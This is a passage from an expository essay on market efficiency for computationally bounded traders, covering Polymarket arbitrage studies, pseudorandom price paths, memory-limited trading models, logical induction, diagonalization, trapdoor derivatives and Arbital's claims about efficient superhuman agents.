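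They distinguish two kinds of arbitrage. "Market rebalancing arbitrage" happens within one market, when the prices of all the possible outcomes don't add up to $1. "Combinatorial arbitrage" happens between markets. Suppose "Team A wins" trades at 55 cents in one market, and "Team A wins by at least two goals" trades at 60 cents in another. The second can't happen without the first, so it shouldn't cost more. A trader can buy YES on the first for 55 cents and NO on the second for 40 cents. Together these cost 95 cents and pay at least $1 whatever happens, or $2 if Team A wins by a single goal.

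Comparing every group of outcomes in one market with every group in another takes on the order of 2^(n+m) comparisons, where n and m are the numbers of outcomes. For two markets with ten outcomes each, that is about a million comparisons, and there are many pairs of markets to check. Saguillo and colleagues narrowed the search to markets that were close in time and about similar topics, then used a large language model to identify logical connections from the markets' descriptions.

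The arithmetic is easy for two markets, even though the number of joint outcomes grows exponentially as markets are added. Two markets with ten outcomes each have at most 100 joint outcomes. Once somebody has listed which of these are possible, a standard method called linear programming quickly finds any arbitrage. The difficult step is reading the rules and understanding how the events are related. The number of joint outcomes becomes a problem only when a trade spans many markets, since ten markets with ten outcomes each have up to ten billion.

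*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) attributes about $10.6 million of the $40 million to YES and NO shares on the same event, and $29 million to sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. A trader can find both kinds of arbitrage by adding up a few prices. Very little of the recorded profit came from connections between markets. That could mean such opportunities were rare or that traders overlooked them, since unnoticed arbitrage produces no profit to record.

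### How much of it could traders use?

Gebele and colleagues find much less, $291,424 for the same twelve months, because they count only trades that clearly locked in a profit. That is about a hundredth of the $29 million for mutually exclusive outcomes alone.

They leave out trades between YES and NO on the same event because Polymarket shows these as two views of a single list of orders. They found only 20 mismatches between the two views in seven days and more than 300 million messages, and these looked like glitches in the data feed. Saguillo and colleagues also group a trader's purchases made up to 950 blocks apart on the blockchain, or roughly half an hour, and allow the trader to leave out unlikely outcomes. A trader who buys the pieces over half an hour risks prices changing before the last purchase, and one who leaves out an unlikely outcome loses money if it happens. Gebele and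 colleagues require a trader to complete the set within ten minutes, or within about ten seconds if the trader uses Polymarket's conversion tool.

That tool makes it possible to compare two kinds of mispricing that are equally easy to compute. Suppose A, B and C are the only candidates in an election. A NO share on A plus a NO share on B always pays the same as $1 plus a YES share on C:

| Winner | NO on A + NO on B | $1 + YES on C |
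|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $1 |
| C | $2 | $2 |

If the two NO shares cost 55 and 60 cents and a YES share on C sells for 20 cents, a trader can buy both NO shares for $1.15, convert them into $1 and a YES share on C, and sell that share for a total profit of 5 cents. The trader can use the money again immediately.

Polymarket has no tool for converting in the other direction. If YES shares on A, B and C cost 40, 35 and 20 cents, a trader can buy all three for 95 cents and be certain of $1, but usually has to wait for the election result to collect it.

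In order-book data from sampled hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which the YES side was too cheap, even after fees, and only 36 in which the NO side was. Under Polymarket's older trading system, which had no conversion tool, the two sides had similar numbers of episodes. The systems also differed in other ways, so this difference doesn't prove the tool was responsible.

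Computational difficulty is unlikely to explain the imbalance. With n outcomes, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which NO shares to convert, but a trader doesn't have to try them all. For each outcome, the trader can compare the price of selling a YES share with the saving from buying a NO share, and take the better of the two. The search in the other direction is just as easy.

The cost of waiting explains more. Suppose a complete set of YES shares costs 98 cents and the event is six months away. If a trader could earn 4 percent a year on cash elsewhere, 98 cents is about what a certain dollar in six months is worth today. The prices don't add up to $1 as they should, but traders gain nothing by correcting them. If the result were due tomorrow, the same 2 cents would be an excellent return.

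The lengths of the episodes fit this account, though the evidence is thin. Gebele and colleagues could measure the exact length of 253 episodes on the YES side, with a median of 16 seconds, but only five on the NO side, with a median of 8 seconds. Another 366 episodes lasted at least 50 minutes.

Traders' profits were also concentrated where conversion was possible. Across their sample, Gebele and colleagues attribute $1.086 million in profit to conversions and only about $32,000 to traders who assembled complete sets to hold until the result. They exclude a suspicious burst of conversions that made about $380,000 in seven minutes. Ten addresses earned about three-quarters of the conversion profit. The typical profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026, which is consistent with more traders competing for the same opportunities.

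### Hard to find or hard to exploit?

The knapsack experiment and Polymarket provide evidence about different obstacles. In the experiment, everyone had the same information and the securities paid out at the end of the round, so waiting and private knowledge can't explain the bad prices. Traders' limited cash and the ban on selling borrowed shares probably made prices worse, but those rules applied to every puzzle, and prices were still much better on the easy ones. This is reasonable evidence that prices get worse when a calculation is too hard for the people trading, even if it would be trivial for a computer.

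On Polymarket, most of the mispricing that researchers have measured was easy to compute and persisted because traders had to tie up money to exploit it. We can't use these measurements to estimate the mispricing that remains because nobody has worked out that two or more markets are connected.

Two changes could help separate the causes. Gebele and colleagues built a prototype tool for the missing conversion, which costs only slightly more to run than the existing one. If Polymarket adopted a similar tool, traders would face the same arithmetic but wouldn't have to wait for their money, so any drop in mispricing on the YES side would be due to the shorter wait. For bets that span several markets, cheaper and better language models would make the logical connections easier to find without changing fees or waiting times. If the price gaps between related markets then closed, that would suggest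 the connections had been too hard to find.

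## Can a market be efficient for traders with limited computing power?

On the hardest puzzle in the knapsack experiment, almost none of the students could tell which prices were wrong, although a laptop could have done so instantly. The prices were therefore nearly efficient for the students but very inefficient for anyone with a laptop. Cryptography offers a way to construct mispricings that no feasible computer could detect.

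### A pattern that nobody can find in time

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string. It is secure if its output is computationally indistinguishable from coin tosses.

Suppose somebody picks a secret seed of 256 bits and feeds it into a generator. Each day the price of a share rises by $1 if the generator's next bit is 1 and falls by $1 if it is 0. Unlike the coin-toss market, this one has a pattern. There are about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible seeds, but after 300 days the chance that a wrong seed also fits the price history is only about 1 in 18 trillion. From then on, past prices determine every future price.

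Anyone who knows the seed can earn $1 a day. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows more generally that if the price moves every day, a trader with a program that computes the price path can profit at every step by computing the next move in advance. The result sets no limit on the trader's computing time. Without the seed, a billion machines each testing a billion seeds a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

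There could be a quicker way to profit than finding the seed, but not if the generator is secure. Suppose a polynomial-time trader holds at most one share, long or short, for n days and makes a total profit of G, which must lie between −n and n. We can turn this trader into a test for telling the generator from coin tosses. Run the trader on a string of n bits and answer "generator" with probability

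(n + G)/2n.

The trader's average profit on coin tosses is zero, so the test outputs "generator" half the time. On the generator's output, the probability of that result is ½ + E[G]/2n, where E[G] is the trader's average profit. A trader who made an average of 1 cent a day would give the test an advantage of half a percentage point, far more than is possible against a secure generator. The average profit must therefore be negligible.

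In this market, computational hardness keeps prices efficient. If P = NP, traders could recover the seed quickly by checking whether any seed beginning with 0 fits the history, which is a question in NP, and then finding the other 255 bits the same way. A secure generator can therefore exist only if P ≠ NP. Even that may not be enough, because security requires problems that are hard on average, and P ≠ NP only guarantees that some are hard in the worst case. Maymin and Weinberger's disagreement about prices like these disappears once the limit on computation is specified, because the prices are efficient for polynomial-time traders but inefficient for traders with unlimited time.

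The guarantee has to be about a randomly chosen seed, because for any particular seed, some very fast trader has it written into its program. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, makes the same point about mathematical questions. The best program for a single question prints the right answer, so a limit on computing power is meaningful only for a collection of questions.

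### Traders with short memories

A few months before Maymin wrote the first version of his paper, Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009) proposed defining efficiency relative to resources such as time or memory in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*. Under this definition, the same market can be efficient for a day trader and inefficient for a hedge fund with more computing power. Maymin cites this framework, but his own argument concerns only the boundary between polynomial time and everything slower.

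In a simple model, the market has one asset and no trading costs, and its daily returns follow a pattern that repeats forever, possibly with fresh random numbers each time. A memory-m strategy takes the last m returns and outputs +1 to bet on a rise, −1 to bet on a fall, or 0 to stay out. Its gain is the expected number of right guesses minus the expected number of wrong ones over one repetition of the pattern. The market is efficient for memory m if no memory-m strategy has a gain above zero.

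A trader who remembers the last two days of returns can exploit the following pattern, but a trader who remembers only the last day will miss it. The returns on days 1 and 2 are independent coin tosses, and day 3 is up if they match and down if they don't. The pattern then starts again with new tosses.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | up |
| up | down | down |
| down | up | down |
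| down | down | up |

All four rows are equally likely. A trader who remembers only day 2 learns nothing about day 3, because an up day is followed by a rise in one row and a fall in another. The same is true of any other pair of neighbouring days. But a trader who remembers two days can bet on a rise whenever the two days match and on a fall whenever they differ. These bets are always right on day 3 and right half the time on the other days, for an average gain of 1 every three days. The trader doesn't need to know which day of the pattern it is.

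The same trick works for any m. If m + 1 coin tosses come before a return that depends on all of them, the market is efficient for memory m but not for memory m + 1. So for any length of memory, there is a market where remembering more helps.

### How short memories can produce bubbles

Trading also changes prices in this model. The model subtracts a strategy's output (+1, −1 or 0) from that day's return, so a correct guess moves the return closer to zero and a wrong guess moves it further away.

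The next example uses a seven-day pattern from the paper. The other rows follow from the model's rules, assuming that a trader doesn't trade when a rise and a fall are equally common.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original return | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Memory-2 guess | down | up | down | up | down | up | down |
| Return afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
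| Memory-3 guess | down | up | down | up | none | up | none |
| Return afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +2 |

Days 3, 5 and 7 look identical to the memory-2 trader because each comes after a fall of 1 and a rise of 1. Two of the three are falls, so the trader bets on a fall every time. Its wrong bet on day 7 pushes that day's return from 2 to 3. The memory-3 trader can tell day 3 apart but not days 5 and 7. Since day 5 is a fall and day 7 is a rise, it doesn't trade on either. Both traders gain 5, but only the memory-2 trader increases the largest return.

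Repeating the process can make the effect much bigger. If the first six returns alternate between −100 and +100 and the last is +101, memory-2 traders shrink the first six to zero over 100 rounds and push the last up to 201. Hasanhodzic and colleagues call this a bubble. They report that bubbles often formed when they tried random patterns. One 20-day pattern turned into a bubble after memory-3 traders acted on it 16 times.

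A "bubble" here means only that some returns become very large. The model has no underlying value for the price to exceed. The bubbles also depend partly on the traders caring about how often they are right rather than how much money they make. In the pattern with returns of 100, a memory-2 trader that cared about money would stop betting on a fall once the last return reached 134, because it would then lose as much on day 7 as it gained on days 3 and 5.

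They also show that traders with short memories can create opportunities for traders with long ones. In their example, returns follow a long pattern with two similar halves. Near the end of each half, the sign of one return depends on earlier returns, but the rule in one half is the opposite of that in the other. A long-memory trader can't tell the halves apart, so it stays out of the market at those two points and gains 2 elsewhere in the pattern.

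Now suppose a short-memory trader goes first. It can predict a return of size 30 in the first half but not the matching one in the second half, so it shrinks the first to 29 and leaves the second at 30. The long-memory trader can now use this difference to tell which half it is in, and its gain rises to 4. If another long-memory trader had gone first, it would have shrunk both returns to 29, and the gain would have stayed at 2.

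In this example, trading on one pattern removes a little of it and makes another easier to exploit, so the market becomes less efficient for traders with more memory. Economists usually expect trading on a pattern to remove it. Hasanhodzic and colleagues suggest that the loss of efficiency could help explain the technological arms race among trading firms. The result depends on traders acting one after another. The researchers defend this assumption by noting that traders update some popular strategies only once a month, which gives faster traders time to respond.

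The model limits how many past price moves a memory-m strategy can use, but not how long the strategy takes to compute. A trader who remembered the last 300 moves of the pseudorandom price path could therefore beat it, because the model permits a strategy that tries every seed. Weinberger uses limits closer to those of real machines. He distinguishes efficiency for traders with a fixed number of internal states from efficiency for machines whose memory grows in proportion to their input, and considers today's markets closer to the first kind.

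### Prices for mathematical statements

In the examples so far, we started with a price path and then considered who could beat it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts with the traders and constructs prices that none of them can beat. The goal was to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

In this market, a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 percent. New proofs arrive every day. On day n, for example, they might cover every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a program that produces a set of orders each day, in time that grows at most polynomially with n. The orders can depend on that day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't cause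 a jump in the number of shares traded.

Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. Every share is then worth $1, and each further purchase earns another 50 cents, so the trader's gains grow without limit.

To define this in general, call a way of making every statement true or false *plausible* on day n if it obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. Let V(n, W) be the value of the trader's cash and shares on day n if W is the plausible way that turns out to be right. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

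{ V(n, W) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

A trader can exploit the market without owning shares in any statement that is ever proved. Suppose "A or B" has a proof but neither A nor B does. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once "A or B" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible case.

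Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's older standard of rationality requires that nobody can offer an agent a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money. Only a logically omniscient agent can meet that standard, because a single theorem it doesn't know is enough to build such a set. The logical induction criterion relaxes the standard by considering only betting strategies that a polynomial-time program can find.

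### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm begins by listing every polynomial-time trader as a program with a timer, much as O'Donnell's algorithm does. A program that runs out of time makes no trade that day. Only the first n traders on the list take part on day n.

Next, the algorithm caps the traders' losses. For each trader and each whole number of dollars b, it makes a copy of the trader that can never lose more than b. If today's trade could lose $8 in some plausible case where the copy has only $2 left to lose, the algorithm shrinks the trade to a quarter of its size. If the original trader would never have lost as much as b, the copy trades exactly as the original would.

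It then combines all the copies into a single firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of

2^(−k−b),

so traders further down the list, and copies with larger budgets, count for less. With these weights, the firm as a whole can never lose more than $2. If any trader on the list exploited the market, one of its copies would gain without limit. The firm would own a fixed fraction of that gain, however small, and could lose at most $2 on everything else, so it would also gain without limit.

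The algorithm must still find prices at which the firm can't gain. Suppose that at a price of p dollars the firm would buy 0.6 − p shares of some statement, where a negative number means a sale. It would buy a tenth of a share at 50 cents and sell a tenth at 70 cents. It wouldn't trade at 60 cents, so the algorithm sets that price.

With many statements, changing one price can change the firm's orders for all the others. Suitable prices can still be found with a rule that raises the price of every share the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of every share it wants to sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the orders depend continuously on prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit, whichever statements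 turn out to be true.

The exact prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The limit is 50 cents on the first day and 25 cents on the second, so the firm's total gain always stays below $1. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any of the traders.

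Without continuity, there might be no suitable prices. For example, the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents and false at any other price. A trader who could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more would win at every price. A continuous trader has to switch gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it neither buys nor sells.

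Grossman and Stiglitz's problem doesn't arise in this market, because the traders don't decide whether research is worth its cost. The algorithm runs all of their programs and moves the prices before they can profit. Someone other than the traders still has to pay for that computation.

### Recognising patterns before the proofs arrive

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no single proof shows this for all inputs. Each statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" can still be proved by running the program on that input. If the run takes 2ⁿ days, proving the statement for n = 50 this way would take about 3 trillion years.

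Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth statement on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept falling below 98 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 2 cents and start again. By repeating this forever, the trader would earn an unlimited amount while never risking more than $1. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are.

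Prices also come to reflect logical relationships between statements. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approach a total of $1, even if nobody can predict which of the three is true. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three together, as in the horse-racing example.

Some sequences have no pattern that a feasible trader can use. Consider the statements "this digit of π is a 7" for digits so far along that nobody can compute them in time, with positions that grow as fast as Ackermann's function. A trader might look for a way to pick out digits that are more likely to be 7s. Let wᵢ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the trader's rule gives to statement i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if

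(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p

for every feasible rule whose weights add up to infinity, including rules that use the market's own prices. For such a sequence, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches p. If the digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, that is 10 cents. The price of any one statement moves to $1 or zero once its proof or refutation arrives.

The prices also come close to Yudkowsky's idea of epistemic efficiency. If the market prices the day's statement at about 80 cents on infinitely many days, about 80 percent of those statements are true, as long as that percentage converges, which it might not. Suppose a billion statements in a row all depend on whether one digit of π is even, and nobody can compute that digit until the last of them has gone by. A price of 50 cents is then reasonable for each, but every price is wrong by 50 cents in the same direction,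 and no feasible trader could have known which.

### How little the guarantee requires

The criterion concerns only what happens over infinite time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price is set to zero on day 23. Traders could buy shares in known theorems for nothing that day, but their profit would be finite. The same applies to any finite number of days, so the criterion doesn't imply that prices are reasonable on any particular day.

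The weights in the algorithm limit how large a trader's finite profit can be. The firm gains less than $1 in total, and its other copies can lose at most $2, so trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader on the list with a budget of $10, the limit is about 4 × 10³³ dollars. The gain could be much smaller in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

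No program can calculate how long to wait for good prices, either. Suppose a program could take any provable statement and, for each level below $1, such as 99 cents, give a day after which the statement's price would always be above that level. Anyone could then decide whether a statement was provable by waiting until either a proof arrived or the price failed to stay above one of the levels after the day given for it. No program can decide provability for every statement in a theory that can describe arithmetic, so the supposed program cannot exist.

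The traders ignore the cost of waiting, and that cost seemed to explain much of the mispricing on Polymarket. A trader who pays 98 cents for a share and waits 3 trillion years for the proof counts the 2 cents as full profit. Real traders wouldn't make that trade, so a real market in these statements could stay mispriced.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. To check a single set of candidate prices, it works out the firm's gain for every way of making the traded statements true or false. With 100 statements there are about 10³⁰ ways, and it may have to check a huge number of price sets. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give an overall running time, since it depends on details such as the order of the traders, but they call it "abysmal". They intend logical induction as a theoretical ideal. The algorithm also can't focus on a question that somebody wants answered.

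A faster algorithm could help, but a logical inductor that can reason about computer programs must always use more computation than the traders it resists. If a polynomial-time program could calculate the prices, so could a trader. Before placing an order, the trader could calculate today's price of the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents", see whether the statement is true, and bet correctly every time. The rule that orders must change continuously with prices wouldn't prevent this, because the trader could order a fixed number of shares.

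The market can be simpler if its traders are more limited. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, states that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. The longer paper explains that if traders were limited to n² steps, for example, the market could run faster but would miss more patterns. Its prices would be efficient only with respect to traders within that limit.

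### Later criticism and extensions

MacFie objects to bets on statements that may have neither a proof nor a refutation, because nobody would ever have to pay. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by valuing shares in every plausible case, as with "A or B", but the trader may never be able to collect the resulting paper gain. MacFie considers only problems that some algorithm can decide.

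He also studies a market in which polynomial-time programs must set the prices as well as choose what to buy. If the bets are about whether formulas have solutions, buyers can exploit the prices infinitely often unless P = NP. This result is much closer to Maymin's claim than anything Maymin proved. But it applies to bets on an NP-complete problem, and share prices don't usually depend on the answers to one.

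Judging prices in MacFie's market by their worst-case accuracy makes 50 cents the best price for every question unless a feasible program can solve the problem exactly. MacFie therefore prefers to judge prices by their average accuracy on questions drawn from a stated distribution. This standard is more useful, but people have to agree on which questions are typical.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises logical induction for setting no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and for giving no useful estimate of how much computation a particular task needs. An economist would want both the limit and the estimate to judge whether a given market could be efficient for a given group of traders.

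*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to decisions. Its agent faces an endless series of choices, such as whether to take a bet on a digit of π. The agent considers hypotheses that recommend a choice and forecast its reward. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose forecasts of high rewards are met. For example, a hypothesis might forecast an average of 30 cents from betting on hard-to-predict digits. If the bets pay an average of 10 cents, the agent should eventually stop following that hypothesis and take a safe 20 cents instead. As with logical induction, this can take a very long time.

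## Can any bounded agent be efficient on every question?

An agent could be efficient on every question in one of three senses: it is always right, no possible observer can predict its errors, or nobody in a particular group, such as human beings, can predict them. No bounded agent can be efficient in either of the first two senses. Efficiency relative to human beings is much harder to rule out, and complexity theory does not do so.

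Even unlimited computing time wouldn't make a program always right. Svozil imagines a price that starts at $1 and rises to $2 once a given computer program stops. Anyone can work out the price on day n by running the program for n steps, but by Turing's theorem no algorithm can always tell whether the price will ever rise.

An efficient agent doesn't have to be always right, as long as observers can't predict the direction of its errors.

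### A sequence built to defeat one forecaster

Diagonalization uses a method to build its own counterexample. For example, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s. If k of the first n bits were 1s, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is a 1. We can build a counterexample by always choosing the next bit to be the one with the lower probability under the rule, or a 1 if there is a tie.

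| Bits so far | Forecast that the next is 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequence alternates forever, but the rule's forecasts never reflect this. Anyone who notices the pattern knows that the forecast is too low before every 1 and too high before every 0.

A better forecaster would notice the pattern too, but the same recipe would then produce a different sequence. For any program F that always gives a probability, let

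xₜ = 0 if F(x₀, …, xₜ₋₁) > ½, and xₜ = 1 otherwise.

Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster that always answers 50 percent also fails, because its sequence consists entirely of 1s.

To exploit the forecaster, an observer needs a copy of its program and enough time to run it before the next bit appears. The observer gives the copy the same history, reads the forecast and bets against it, which takes barely more computing than the forecast itself. An observer without a copy must look for a pattern in the bits and might not be able to find one.

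### A losing market for every trader

Svozil applies the same idea to trading. Suppose a share price moves by 10 percent every day. It falls if the trader owns shares, rises if the trader has sold short, and can rise or fall if the trader has no position. The table shows this for a trader who owns one share on the first day, is short one share on the second and then stops trading.

| Day | Position | Price before | Price after | Gain |
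|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | long | $100 | $90 | −$10 |
| 2 | short | $90 | $99 | −$9 |
| 3 | none | $99 | $108.90 | $0 |

Svozil proves that for every computable trader there is a computable price path on which every long or short position loses, even if trading is free and the trader has unlimited time to compute. The price doesn't have to react to the trader's orders, because another program can use the trader's program to generate the whole path in advance.

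Although every trader would lose money on some price path, there is no single path on which all traders would lose, because anyone who has sold short makes money when the price falls. In the example, a trader who took the opposite positions would have gained $19, though that trader would lose money on a different path.

The theorem rules out a trading program that profits in every possible market. It gives no reason to expect real prices to move against any particular trader. A price that never moved would also prevent every trader from profiting, but in this construction a trader loses on every position even though a profit is possible every day. Svozil describes the construction as a reformulation of known ideas rather than a new impossibility result.

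The theorem assumes that the trader's program outputs exact numbers. If it instead outputs closer and closer approximations to its intended position, the program that generates the prices may never be able to determine whether that position is exactly zero. Svozil constructs a trader of this kind that makes money on at least one day on every computable path with moves of a fixed percentage. But for every such trader, there is some path on which its total profit never rises above zero.

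A trader could also choose between long and short by tossing a coin in private. Someone who had only the trader's program then couldn't make every position lose, but the trader still wouldn't be guaranteed a profit. If the price moves are fair coin tosses, the trader's average gain is zero whatever it does.

Even knowing the market's program wouldn't guarantee that a trader is efficient on every question. A trader that always matches the market's next move and a market that always moves against the trader can't both exist. If each program waits to finish simulating the other before it acts, neither ever acts.

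### An observer with more time

The sequence and the price path each defeat a single program. The time hierarchy theorem supplies problems that defeat every program within a given time limit. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the original version in 1965. In the modern version, f(n) and g(n) are time limits that a program can keep track of without exceeding them. If

f(n) · log f(n) / g(n) → 0

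as n grows, then programs can solve some yes-or-no problem in about g(n) steps but not in about f(n) steps. For example, there is a problem that takes more than n² steps but no more than about n³.

The proof uses diagonalization. Each input to the problem is the code of a program. The task is to run that program on its own code, stop it if it takes more than about n³ steps, and give the opposite of its answer. A program that needs only n² steps finishes in time if its code is long enough, and adding lines that do nothing can make it long enough. Such a program therefore gives the wrong answer when the input is its own code.

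This result doesn't depend on whether P = NP. So however much time an agent has, an observer with sufficiently more time could find its errors on some questions and know their direction. But this is a worst-case result. A program limited to n² steps must fail on infinitely many inputs, but those inputs might all be as unusual as questions about the program's own code.

The observer might also be impossible to build. If an agent already used every computer on Earth, nobody could run a larger calculation to check its answers. That agent could be efficient relative to every observer that existed, even though it wouldn't be efficient relative to every mathematically possible observer.

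### A number whose maker knows the answer

Some observers don't need more computing power than the agent. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes a derivative whose contract contains a 10,000-digit number. The contract pays if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. A seller who creates the number by multiplying two random primes can estimate the contract's value about as well as anyone can forecast unemployment. According to the article, even a sophisticated investor would have "no idea what to pay for it".

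That is a little too strong, because the last digit of the number gives some information about its prime factors. If that digit is 7, the factors must end either in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9, and the two cases are about equally likely.

Suppose everyone agrees that unemployment has a 60 percent chance of rounding to 3 percent, and will otherwise round to 4 percent. A contract that pays $1 million is then worth $600,000 if the number's prime factors end in 3 and 9, and nothing if they end in 1 and 7. A forecaster who can't factor the number should value the contract at $300,000.

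This forecaster can be perfectly calibrated. Given 1,000 such numbers, it puts the chance that the primes end in 3 and 9 at 50 percent each time, and they do for about 500 of the numbers. Someone who knows the factors can still beat it every time. At a price of $300,000, they can buy the contracts worth $600,000 and sell the ones worth nothing, making $300,000 on each.

The forecaster doesn't have to accept those trades. If the person who made the number offers to sell the contract for $300,000, the forecaster has reason to suspect that it is worthless, as with Akerlof's used cars. Refusing avoids the loss, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and the seller still knows which way the estimate is wrong.

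In a variant from a presentation by Arora and colleagues, the contract pays $1 million if the Dow Jones index in a year matches the first five digits of a factor. The slides show question marks instead of a fair price, but a buyer can calculate one if the primes are random. Each prime is about equally likely to begin with any of 90,000 five-digit numbers, so the chance of a match is about 2 in 90,000 wherever the index ends up, and the contract is worth about $22 to the buyer. If the index is equally likely to finish at any of 10,000 levels, the seller knows whether the contract is worth nothing, $100 or $200.

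Unlike diagonalization, this argument relies on the unproven assumption that factoring is hard. Even if it is, finding only the last digit of a factor could be easier. The article claims that the contract is hard to price but doesn't prove it. If P = NP, an agent could in principle recover the secret behind any trapdoor of this kind, but the time hierarchy theorem would still hold.

The trapdoor argument is more relevant to superhuman agents, though, because the observer can be an ordinary person with a laptop.

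### Yudkowsky's claim about superhuman agents

Yudkowsky's account of efficiency appears on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote much of the material on AI. Arbital's *Superintelligent* defines a superintelligence as an agent that, in every area of thought, is either far better than every human or as good as possible, as in tic-tac-toe, where nobody can improve on good human play. Such an agent would still be bounded and wouldn't know everything.

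An efficient agent might not know how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun. But if a person could see that its estimate was likely to be 10 percent too low, the agent could follow the same reasoning and raise the estimate. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* compares this to the market for widely traded shares, where prices are sometimes badly wrong but people can't reliably predict the corrections.

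An agent can be superhuman without being efficient. A program can play a game far better than any person and still have strange weaknesses that sometimes lead it to make moves human masters can see are wrong. According to the rough dates in Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, chess programs always beat people by 2006, but human advice could still improve their play until around 2016.

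Yudkowsky's claim has an exception for private information. According to Arbital, knowing better than a superintelligence is at least as implausible as predicting a 20 percent rise in Microsoft's share price six months ahead "without any private information". Whoever multiplied the primes has no private information in the information-theory sense, so the exception covers trapdoors only if the term includes the results of calculations that others can't do. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it makes the claim weaker than it might sound.

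A bounded agent can also give inconsistent answers. Suppose an agent gives a mathematical statement A a 30 percent chance of being true. It is then asked for the chance that A and another statement, B, are both true. Thinking about B suggests a way to prove A, so the agent answers 45 percent. The chance of both can't be higher than the chance of A alone, so anyone who compares the answers can see that they conflict.

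Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* uses an example like this to explain why a bounded agent can't be perfectly consistent. It claims only that people won't be able to predict any large inconsistency in advance, because the agent can find and remove whatever people can find with little effort. It also allows for exceptions, such as inconsistencies that do the agent no harm and so aren't worth removing, or an unusual design that works well without being consistent.

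### Two assumptions that fail

An unsigned comment on Arbital gives a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The proof assumes that the superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about, and that it is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If people could predict an error, the superintelligence could predict it too, and would already have corrected it.

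A trapdoor violates the assumption about predicting errors, because the person who multiplied the primes can predict the agent's error and the agent can't.

The assumption about correcting bias fails for statements about the agent's own answer, like the ones about today's price in logical induction. Suppose a statement is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 50 percent. Anyone who sees the agent's probability can then tell whether it is too high or too low. Even if the agent knows this in advance and has unlimited computing power, it can't correct the error, because whether the statement is true depends on the probability the agent gives.

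No agent is literally efficient relative to every person on every question. But an agent could be efficient relative to people who have no secret about the answer, on questions whose answers don't depend on what the agent says. Most questions people would want to ask it meet these conditions.

### Do hard problems give people an advantage?

NP-hardness doesn't refute this narrower claim. If P ≠ NP, every fast program fails on some knapsack problems. But to show that a superhuman agent is inefficient, a person would have to predict the direction of its errors on those problems, and people have even less computing power, as the Melbourne experiment showed. Likewise, predicting an order book is PSPACE-complete, which is as much of an obstacle for human traders as for machines.

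People could still do better if human brains could solve hard problems quickly by some method that no computer could imitate. Nobody has found such a method, and the theorems about hardness give no reason to expect one.

More plausibly, a person would have a better rule of thumb than the agent for a particular kind of question. According to Arbital, an efficient agent must learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people or institutions use. There is a simple way to come close to this for a limited group of people.

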